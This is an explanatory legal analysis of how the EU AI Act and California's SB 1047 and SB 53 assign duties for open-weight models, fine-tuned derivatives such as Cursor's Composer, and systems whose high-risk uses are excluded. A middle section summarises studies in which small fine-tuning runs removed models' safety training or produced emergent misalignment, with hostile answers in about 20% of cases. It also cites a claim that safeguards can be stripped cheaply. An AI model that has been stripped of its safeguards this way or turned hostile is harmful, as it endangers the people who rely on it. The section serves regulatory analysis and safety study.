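Muse Glimmer's licence does meet the Commission's conditions. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that sets no limits on who may use the product, where or for what. Meta can therefore claim the exemption as long as Glimmer stays below the systemic-risk threshold and the published information is complete enough.

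The third case, Muse Spark Open, is a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published in October, describes a licence "with limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free. This wording implies that some developers have to pay, which the Commission counts as monetisation. The model's licence therefore probably disqualifies it.

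It may also be too large. A common estimate of training compute is six operations times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model learns from. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, so it would cross Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta did not give a compute figure in its announcement, but training runs of that length are not unusual. Reaching California's threshold would take about 400 trillion tokens. On this estimate, which leaves out any other computation that the laws may count, Meta could have Europe's heaviest model duties but none under California's frontier law for the same model.

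Meta thus put the freest licence on the model most likely to qualify for the exemption. That fits the Act's incentives, but it also fits an ordinary commercial motive, because a company has more revenue to protect in its best model.

### The charge of open-washing

Critics use the term "open-washing" for presenting a model as open while withholding much of what others would need to study or rebuild it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse made the charge in detail in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024). They assessed more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licensing. Many models that their makers called open source were open-weight at best, and many providers withheld information about their data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence, particularly once a law gives benefits to models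 labelled open.

The European Open Source AI Index applies this approach to individual models. Its entry on Llama 4 lists an adequate model card, a short technical description that also covers the architecture, but no datasheet describing the training data and no scientific paper. It also records that the OSI does not recognise the licence. On the OSI's forum, contributors to *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* accuse Meta of redefining "open source" for its own benefit, and one also objects that the Llama 4 licence excludes Europeans.

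Meta says, in response to an FAQ question about whether Llama models are open source, that it offers them under a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. It does not claim that they meet the OSI's definition. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader case in an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on in August. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States needs open models to compete with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's. On this view, a model that thousands of companies can download and adapt is valuable even if its training data stays secret.

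Both sides can be right, because a model can be very useful to developers but hard for researchers to examine. Under the AI Act, it matters more whether an open-washed model gets legal relief. Llama 4, the target of much of the criticism, does not. Muse Glimmer might, although Meta has withheld its training data and code. In *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, welcomes Glimmer's "true open source licence" but adds that the model is not fully open source. The Act's exemption requires a lab to publish a model's weights, architecture and information on use, but not its training data or code.

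Yew and colleagues object to labs that accept lighter duties for releasing a model's weights but give little back. Their objection extends to models that hardly anyone can afford to run, though the hardware a model requires can change quickly. Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory, which used to require a rack of servers, but Meta says two Apple desktop computers can now hold it.

The dispute has so far had no legal effect on older models. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models began, so it has until August 2027 to produce the required documentation. A qualifying open-source licence would have exempted Meta from this requirement.

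### Licences that exclude Europe

A lab can also avoid a provider's duties by staying out of the EU market. A lab that runs its own model can block European customers, but one that publishes weights can't control who copies them, so it puts the restriction in the licence.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. The clause first appeared with Llama 3.2 in 2024 and does not affect text-only models. When a developer asked about Llama 3.3 in the Hugging Face thread *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta's team replied that the 70-billion-parameter model was text only.

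The restriction depends on where the licensee is based, not where people use the product. According to Meta's FAQ, an American company can build a product on a multimodal Llama model and sell it in the EU, and its developers can even do the work in an EU office. A European affiliate of that company may not take part in development or distribution. In the hiring case, an American vendor could build a tool that uses the model to read scanned CVs and sell it to the employer in Dublin, but an Irish vendor could not build or sell an identical tool.

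Meta has since moved away from this approach. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that in July 2026 Meta removed the EU ban on multimodal models and the limit of 700 million users from the terms for its paid online service. Muse Glimmer is multimodal, and its Apache 2.0 license excludes no territory. Meta also placed its closed Muse Spark model on the EU market in April 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The EU ban still applies to people who download the multimodal Llama models.

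Tencent, the Chinese technology company, went further. Its *Hunyuan Image 3.0 Community License Agreement* (September 2025) opens with a statement in capital letters that it does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The *Hunyuan 3D 2.0 Community License Agreement* (January 2025) used the same words. The restriction depends on where the model is used, not on the company's nationality, so an American vendor that may use the model at home has no licence to use it in Dublin.

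### Who becomes the provider when a lab excludes the EU

The Commission's guidelines cover what happens if an excluded model reaches Europe anyway. Suppose a lab outside the EU supplies its model to a vendor outside the EU, and the vendor builds it into a hiring tool and sells the tool in Ireland. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market at the moment the tool arrives. The next step depends on what the lab has said:

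1. If the lab has not excluded the EU, the lab is the provider of the model, although it never dealt with a European customer.
2. If the lab has "in a clear and unequivocal way" excluded distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products, the vendor becomes the provider of the model as well as of the tool.

Meta's clause would probably not pass this test. It denies European companies a licence, but Meta says in its FAQ that others may sell products containing the model in Europe. Because Meta has not excluded those sales, it most likely remains the provider and is still bound by the Act. Tencent's wording is much clearer and more likely to move the provider role to the vendor.

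Even Tencent's position has a weak point. The company published HunyuanImage 3.0 on Hugging Face, where people in the EU can download it, and the guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as one way of placing it on the market. The rule on exclusions was written for models first made available outside the EU. Tencent could answer that its licence excludes Europe, which shows that it was not offering the model there. No court has decided whether such an exclusion is enough when people in the EU can still download the model.

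A vendor that did become the model's provider would have to summarise training data it has never seen and write technical documentation for tests that someone else ran. If the model had systemic risk, the vendor would also have to evaluate it and reduce its dangers. The Commission wanted every general-purpose model used in the EU to meet the Act's requirements. The rule always makes some company responsible for meeting them, but it does not give that company the means to comply.

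The rule will also apply to few careful companies, because a vendor that respects Tencent's licence will not bring the model to Europe and so never becomes the provider. The vendors that do become providers are those that ignore the licence, fail to read it or make a private arrangement with the lab. For everyone else, the rule works as a warning to choose a different model. That may protect Europeans, but it also means European start-ups lose access to a free model.

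### Other explanations for the exclusions

The news site IO+ wrote that Meta's exclusion "seems to be motivated" by the AI Act's requirements. This was the outlet's inference, and the clause's scope and timing fit it poorly. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to both text and multimodal models, so a company trying to avoid them would have little reason to exclude only multimodal ones. Meta also introduced the clause almost a year before those duties began, and dropped it from its online service just before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

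Data protection is a better candidate. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' posts after the Irish data protection authority asked it to. The next month, Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal model from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Llama 4's training data includes public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant, according to ConductAtlas's summary of the model card. Photographs of identifiable people could add to the legal risk, which would explain why Meta singled out models that work with images.

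Tencent's list of territories is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea all have strict data-protection laws, but the United Kingdom had no general AI law when Tencent wrote the licences. Copyright rules or a wish to save on legal advice could also explain the list.

### Where the safeguards go

A lab that runs its own model can check prompts and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and repair the model after a mistake. It gives up these powers over any copy others download. Meta confirms it cannot see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model produces. A lab can still train safeguards into the model, publish them alongside it or write them into the licence.

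Training is the only one of these safeguards that stays in every copy of the model. Because the weights would be public, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training rather than treating the open release as a reason to do less. It reported that the model met the release thresholds Meta itself had set in its framework for severe risks. Another company can still weaken the protection by fine-tuning the model.

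Safeguards that a lab publishes separately from its model only work if someone installs them. Meta offers a set of tools called Llama Protections. The best known is Llama Guard, a smaller model that reads prompts and answers and flags harmful content. To use it, a company that builds on Llama has to download it, connect it to its product and pay for the extra computing power. The main model works just as well without Llama Guard, so each company decides for itself whether to add it.

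Meta leaves much of the safety work to these companies. ConductAtlas reports that the Llama 4 model card makes developers responsible for safety testing and for reducing the risks of any use beyond the languages and image inputs that Meta supports. Meta's FAQ also refers developers to a guide on responsible use. A standard filter would not be enough for the hiring tool. Llama Guard screens for content such as threats or instructions for crime, so it would not catch an unfairly low score for a qualified applicant. The vendor would have to write its own tests for unfair ranking.

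The licence is the weakest of the three safeguards. Meta forbids developers from hiding known dangers of their systems from users, and asks people to report violations. It depends on those reports because it cannot watch how anyone uses the downloaded model.

Vendors sometimes get access to a lab's model through a host. Baseten, Together AI and several other companies sell online access to Muse Spark Open, and they can filter everything that passes through their servers. Hosts could replace the lab's monitoring most easily, but they have no duty to do so because they have no role under the AI Act. When a vendor runs the model on its own computers, there is no host to filter its use.

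European law only partly fills the gap. The vendor's high-risk duties, once they start, will apply whatever model it builds on. A lab whose open-weight model has systemic risk must do most of its work on reducing that risk before release, because it will have little control afterwards. For an ordinary product built on a smaller model, such as a homework helper, the Act requires neither the lab nor the vendor to add a content filter, whether the model is open or closed. But a closed lab often runs a filter anyway, to protect its reputation and its servers, so the vendor's customers benefit even if the vendor does nothing. Other laws may still give the vendor a reason to act. The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability, for example, and EU product liability law has its own exception for open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

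No survey appears to have counted how many companies that build on open-weight models add the recommended filters. Download figures for Llama Guard would not show this, because a company can download a filter without using it, or use another supplier's. Hosts could report how many of their customers turn filtering on, but neither the AI Act nor Meta's licence requires them to.

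## Who is responsible once another company has fine-tuned a model?

A company that fine-tunes another firm's general-purpose model rarely becomes responsible for that model under the AI Act. The original developer keeps its duties for the version it released, and usually no one has model duties for the changes. A company that retrains a model on a very large scale is the exception. Under the Act's preamble, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when, so the European Commission set out a test in its 2025 guidelines.

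### The one-third rule

A "downstream modifier" is a company that changes a general-purpose model made by another company. In principle, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission turned this principle into a rule of thumb based on training compute, which a company can apply in four steps:

1. Check who made the change. The rule applies only to outsiders. If the original lab trains its model further, or pays a contractor to do so, the result still counts as the same model and the lab's existing duties cover it.
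2. Compare the compute. An outsider becomes a provider if its modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.
3. If the outsider does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, use a fixed one instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.
4. Work out the duties. The new provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

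If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the heavier duties.

Suppose the lab in the hiring case trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The vendor then fine-tunes the model on a million old job applications of about 1,000 tokens each.

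| Training on the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Fixed line, if the vendor cannot estimate the original figure | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| The vendor's fine-tuning | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 |

The vendor's fine-tuning amounts to one five-thousandth of the threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the number of tokens differs, and the vendor would have to fine-tune the model on five billion job applications to become a provider of it.

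The fixed threshold is much stricter because it is based on the assumption that the original model only just reached its legal category. A lab that keeps its compute secret can therefore cause its customers to become providers after less fine-tuning. The European Commission lists computing resources in the documentation for authorities but not in the documentation for companies that build on the model, so the vendor has no clear right to the number that determines its role. This will seldom matter in practice, since even 79 billion tokens is far more than a hiring vendor would use.

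### Repeated changes, merged models and distillation

The guidelines do not explain how to count a series of modifications. Suppose one vendor adds 20% to a model's original training compute and sells the result to a second vendor, which adds another 20% of the original amount. Neither vendor has passed the one-third threshold, so neither becomes the model's provider, even though together they have increased its training compute by 40%.

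A single company could also split a large retraining into instalments. The sensible reading is that the instalments add up, because the Commission treats all of a lab's own later training as part of one model's life. But the guidelines apply that idea only to the original lab. Some companies already train in very small steps. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has used its users' reactions to ship an improved version of its Composer model several times a day, according to its *Composer* page. No such update would come near a third if counted separately.

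A company can also merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. The European Commission counts the compute behind both original models when it checks a merged model for systemic risk, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 operations each would produce a model of 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. The company that merged them is not a provider under the one-third rule, because it used so little compute itself. But the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the company as a provider by applying the underlying principle of a significant change.

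In distillation, a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the stronger model, though its systemic-risk count includes the compute used to generate private training data. For an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens generated by a far more capable model takes 4.8 × 10^20 operations, or 500 times less, but the fine-tuned model may gain abilities that would have taken much more compute to develop from scratch.

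In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and copy their capabilities. The American lab is not the provider of a model copied this way, and the copy does not include any safeguards the lab ran as filters on its own servers.

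### How little training it takes to weaken a safeguard

The amount of compute a company uses to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how the training affects the model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary data with no harmful content also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a vendor could damage a safeguard without meaning to.

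In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When asked a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, even though this training used about the same amount of compute.

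Even if each example were 1,000 tokens long, 6,000 examples would total only six million tokens. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about 2.5 × 10^18 operations, less than 1/800,000 of the one-third threshold.

These experiments used old models, and they do not show how often real vendors weaken safeguards. A vendor can also use fine-tuning to make a model safer. More recently, the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from a much stronger model, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, for "a few thousand dollars in compute". The committee was arguing against American reliance on Chinese models and did not present this as an experimental result.

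If the claim is right, the work would still be well below the line. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $3,000 buys 1,500 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. With the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, this comes to about 2.7 × 10^21 operations. That is about a twelfth of the fixed line for an ordinary model and less than 1/1,200 of the one for a model with systemic risk.

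### Why the Commission set the line so high

The Commission did not intend to cover most fine-tuning. Its FAQ says the "vast majority of developers" should be able to build on existing models without a provider's duties. Its approach also follows general EU product law, under which only important changes turn an existing product into a new one. The threshold is a proportion instead of a fixed number, which avoids penalising companies that work with large models, since these need more compute for each token of training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the threshold but expects more to do so as companies spend more on fine-tuning.

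The Commission also reasons that the original lab could not reasonably have foreseen how a modification of this size would change the systemic risk, so someone else has to assess it. This implies that a lab with a systemic-risk model should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. For an open-weight model, that would include the chance that someone removes the safeguards cheaply.

The obvious objection is that small modifications can greatly change a model's risk. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) discusses a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify modifications by their effects instead. Such a rule would fit the evidence on safeguards better, but it would be harder to apply in advance than a rule based on compute, because a company would have to test its fine-tuned model to know its role.

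For ordinary models, a lower threshold would achieve little, because a provider's duties are only paperwork and would not make a fine-tuner restore a safeguard. The threshold matters mainly for systemic-risk models, where a new provider would have to test for dangers and reduce them. Even there, a lower threshold would work only on companies that mean to comply, since someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to notify the Commission.

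High-risk systems are subject to a separate test, "substantial modification", which does not depend on compute. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining such a system meets this test only if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment. Yew and colleagues suggest that a deployer might steer a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it so that it can argue it made no substantial modification.

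A court can also look at what caused the harm. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese case of AlienChat, a chatbot app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added around the model had led it to produce the material. Such components would not count under the one-third rule, because adding them involves no training.

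### A coding model built on Chinese weights

Cursor's Composer is a rare commercial product that appears to exceed the one-third threshold. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi. One of Cursor's founders called the omission "a miss".

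According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company retrained Kimi on a large collection of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the training process rewards good solutions. On Cursor's own test of programming ability, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi to 61.3 for Composer 2.

About a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi, according to a post by Cursor's Lee Robinson that Dataconomy reproduced. Cursor therefore used about three times the original compute, or about nine times the one-third threshold. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says it contributed 85% of the compute, or about 5.7 times the original amount.

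Some of that compute may not count, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts at tasks. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the parameters. Composer 2 would still exceed the threshold if more than a ninth of Cursor's compute went into such updates.

If Cursor supplies Composer in the EU, it therefore looks like the provider of a new model. Its best counter-argument is that Composer is too narrow to be general-purpose. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said the model "won't help you do your taxes" or write poems. The European Commission exempts models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, but programming is much broader than either. The Commission also treats code as text, and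 Composer can search the web, answer questions and write plans.

Composer may even count as a model with systemic risk. Moonshot reported that it trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Because K2 has 32 billion parameters active at a time, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's upper threshold of 10^25. If K2.5 took at least as much and Cursor's shares are right, the total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 for Composer 2 and 2 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. Cursor could then have the heaviest duties even though Moonshot, which developed the original model, does not. These estimates are rough because Cursor has not published a compute total and its shares may include work that the Commission would not count.

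| Company | Part in Composer | Likely role under the AI Act | Model duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Trained and published Kimi K2.5 | Provider of Kimi K2.5 | Those for Kimi, with less paperwork if the licence qualifies as open-source |
| Fireworks AI | Ran the model for Cursor during reinforcement learning | None | None |
| Cursor | Retrained the model and sells it under its own name | Provider of Composer | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary for its changes; possibly all systemic-risk duties |
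| A company whose programmers use Composer | Uses the finished product | Deployer | None |

Cursor doesn't mention the AI Act on its Composer page or in the main text of its technical report, so it is unclear whether it accepts this role. The main text covers tests of how well Composer follows instructions, handles interruptions and avoids unwanted edits, but not whether Kimi's safeguards survived the retraining. Safeguards can also lower a supplier's benchmark score. OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the benchmark tasks given to GPT-5.4, and Cursor scored each of them as zero.

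Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought it, which moved responsibility for Composer into a larger group. The two companies are also training a much bigger model from scratch. Whichever company sells that model under its own name will be an ordinary provider, and the one-third rule won't be needed to establish that.

Most companies that build on open weights do far less training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House report, Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb's compute is not public, but adapting a model to customer support would normally take far less than a third of the original training compute. In that case, only Alibaba has duties for the model, and they cover Qwen as Alibaba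 released it. A company in Airbnb's position may still have duties for the assistant as a system, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

Companies below the threshold also have no duty under the rules for models to name the model they fine-tuned. The House Homeland Security Committee complains that renamed versions of open-weight models are hard to trace. If a researcher found a serious flaw in Kimi or Qwen, the model's developer would not know which products had inherited it.

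### Fine-tuning on someone else's servers

A lab can also sell fine-tuning as a service. The vendor uploads its job applications, the lab trains a private version of its model on them, and the vendor uses that version online without receiving the weights. The lab can screen the training data and test the new version, as well as monitor its use.

Hosting the fine-tuning may also change who is responsible for the result. The European Commission decides case by case whether the lab or the customer has modified the model, and notes that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the lab counts as the modifier, the tuned version is still the lab's own model, and all the lab's duties apply to it however little compute the tuning took. If the vendor instead downloads an open-weight model and trains it on the same applications, nobody has model duties for the result. So a lab that wants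 less responsibility for its customers' versions has a reason to release weights instead of hosting them, although it gives up the income from hosting.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the developer keeps the weights and hosts the fine-tuned version for the customer. Qi and colleagues and Betley and colleagues both produced less safe versions of OpenAI's models through the company's own fine-tuning service, though OpenAI may have tightened its checks since then.

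Cursor had access to Kimi through a platform run by Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). After each training step, Cursor sent the updated weights to Fireworks, which ran the new version to generate the next round of attempts. Fireworks therefore held working copies of the model throughout this stage, but Cursor controlled the training and put its name on the product. Like other hosts, such a platform could check how its customers' training affects a model's safeguards, but the one-third rule does not require it to.

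### Two Californian answers

California's legislature took another approach in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned one of these would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. This compute threshold was 30% of the 10^26 operations above which a model could be covered, close to the Commission's one-third threshold. But it was a fixed number, so for a model trained with 10^27 operations it would have been only 3% of the original training compute.

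The greater difference was in how SB 1047 treated models fine-tuned below the threshold. It called them "covered model derivatives" and kept the original developer responsible for them. That developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or other critical harm, so someone would always have had a safety duty for a fine-tuned frontier model. Developers of open-weight models objected that they would be responsible for changes they could not see or stop.

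SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no category for derivatives. It counts the computation used in the original training run plus any the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A lab that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 therefore crosses the 10^26 threshold and becomes a frontier developer. The lab must also publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

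Under SB 53, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. A company could fine-tune an open-weight frontier model with 9 × 10^25 operations, three times SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning, and have no duties under SB 53. The original developer's framework and reports would cover the model it released, but no company would have to assess the fine-tuned version.

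## Can a supplier leave high-risk duties to its customers by limiting the intended purpose?

A company can take over a provider's duties without training a model, by using someone else's system for a high-risk purpose. The AI Act classifies most systems by their intended purpose, which the provider defines. A supplier that rules out hiring in everything it publishes can therefore leave the high-risk duties to any customer that uses its product for hiring anyway. Ruling it out only in the terms of service probably won't be enough, if the European Commission keeps to the draft guidelines it published in May 2026.

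### How a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a provider's advertising and public statements, as well as its instructions, count towards the intended purpose. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose that the provider could have expected.

A customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system to a high-risk one. Rebranding gives the companies the most flexibility. If a recruitment agency sells the vendor's scoring tool under its own name, the agency becomes the provider, but the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract. Clauses that exclude high-risk uses matter most when a customer changes the purpose of an ordinary system.

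In all three cases the original provider gives up its role but must still cooperate with the new one, and the July 2026 amendments spelled out how. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider must, where relevant:

- hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance;
- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

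The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

Suppose the vendor in the hiring case also sells an office assistant, which it describes as a tool for drafting letters and summarising meetings. The employer in Dublin uploads 300 CVs and has the assistant score each applicant.

The employer has changed the assistant's purpose and is now the provider of a high-risk hiring system. If the vendor has no exclusion clause, it must help the employer meet a provider's duties. For example, if the vendor knows that the assistant can give the same CV different scores on different days, it must tell the employer and let the employer run tests.

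With an exclusion clause, the employer has the same duties but no right to this help. It would have to document a system it did not build and cannot inspect, so in practice it can comply only if it stops using the assistant to score applicants. If it keeps scoring them this way, applicants are left with a legal provider that cannot carry out a provider's duties.

The vendor can write the clause in a few sentences, and it removes the only duty the vendor would have had towards the employer. The July amendments made that duty more demanding, which also gave suppliers more reason to exclude high-risk uses.

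The exemption leaves two issues unresolved. First, a literal reading makes all of Article 25(2) inapplicable, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. The legislators probably did not intend this, because the rest of the exemption mentions only cooperation and documents. Second, Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, has no matching exemption for excluded uses. The employer could argue that the vendor owes it such an agreement, and the vendor could answer that it had refused to supply anything for hiring.

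### The Commission's test for broadly marketed systems

Most suppliers describe their AI assistants more broadly than this vendor does, selling one product for many kinds of work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers these suppliers. If a provider presents a system as broadly usable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk from the start. This applies particularly where the system is capable of the high-risk use and the provider could reasonably foresee it.

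A provider can't rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all its materials. The Commission takes these to include contracts and usage policies as well as advertising.

The test also changes the customer's role, because a customer can become the provider by repurposing a system only if the system was not already high-risk. An employer that ranks applicants with a broadly marketed assistant is therefore just a deployer, and the vendor has all the provider's duties.

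| How the vendor presents its office assistant | Is the assistant high-risk? | Who is the provider when the employer ranks applicants? | What does the vendor owe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For letters and meeting summaries, with no mention of hiring | No | The employer | Documents, known failures and technical access |
| For letters and meeting summaries, with high-risk uses clearly excluded in all materials | No | The employer | No cooperation under Article 25(2) |
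| For any task in any department, with no exclusions | Yes | The vendor | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| Hiring excluded in the terms of service, but CV ranking shown on a sales page | Yes | The vendor | All the duties of a high-risk provider |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that suppliers may find it hard to rebut. That reading is fair, but a court may reject the presumption. The Act's definition depends on what the provider has specified, whereas the Commission infers a purpose partly from what the provider left out. The Commission also counts a foreseeable use towards the intended purpose, although it acknowledges elsewhere in the draft that foreseeable misuse lies outside it. A supplier that never mentioned hiring could raise both points in its defence. A supplier that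 advertised its assistant for "any task" would have a weaker case, because that description covers hiring.

The guidelines won't bind the courts even in their final form, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. National authorities will probably still use the guidelines as a starting point.

The test also has a practical weakness, because it concerns how a supplier describes its product. A supplier could pass by editing its brochures while its assistant continues to rank CVs for anyone who asks. The general principles in the Commission's draft do not require a supplier to block an excluded use or look for customers who ignore the exclusion.

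The EU is stricter about AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A ban, which the European Commission lists as taking effect in December 2026, covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any other system for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amending law, lists measures such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It also lists usage restrictions, but the measures as a whole must demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently less likely. A similar rule for hiring would depend on whether the assistant does in fact rank applicants.

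### Has the Commission finished the guidelines?

The European Commission appears not to have published the final classification guidelines by early December 2026. It missed its original deadline of 2 February and published the draft on 19 May. Its consultation page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists 23 July as the last day for comments.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software supplier Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised to adopt the final text by the end of the year. But *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable.

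The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 25 itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. It confirmed in a footnote to the May draft that it was preparing them, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) described the work as still under way in June. As far as public sources show, these guidelines have not appeared either. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, another document that companies need before the high-risk rules for listed uses begin in December 2027.

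Until the Commission publishes its Article 25 guidelines, suppliers have no official guidance on how prominent an exclusion must be to remove their duty to cooperate. The Act requires the provider to specify the exclusion "clearly", and the Commission could require the same consistency as in its classification draft.

### What the large chatbot suppliers exclude

The biggest suppliers' usage policies cover hiring, credit and education, but mostly by requiring human review. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, education and credit. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, required human supervision of automated decisions that could harm people's rights in fields such as employment and finance.

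Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 listed CV screening, creditworthiness decisions and school admissions among its high-risk uses, and required review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI was involved. These conditions applied to consumer products but not to dealings between businesses, so a hiring tool whose scores only a recruiter sees might not have been covered.

None of these rules excludes hiring. A policy that forbids hiring decisions without human review implicitly allows them with review, and under the May draft it is hard to argue that a use the supplier allows falls outside the intended purpose. DLA Piper also notes that providers of general-purpose AI often mention human resources, recruitment and public-sector decisions in their marketing.

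If the Commission keeps its test, a general chatbot sold on these terms could count as a high-risk system. The supplier would then have to either comply as a provider or exclude the high-risk uses outright. This applies to finished products such as ChatGPT. A lab that sells developers access to a model supplies a model, not a system, and a vendor that builds a hiring tool on that model is the provider of the tool in any case.

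In education, the European Commission places tutoring and practice exercises outside the high-risk category, but includes systems that evaluate work counting towards a final grade. In one of its examples, a learning assistant meant to give feedback writes a report on each student at the end of a unit. The assistant becomes high-risk because teachers also use the reports when they set grades. When Anthropic launched Claude for Education in April 2025, it suggested that teachers use the product to give individual feedback on essays. To keep such a product outside the category, a supplier would have to make clear that the feedback must not influence grades.

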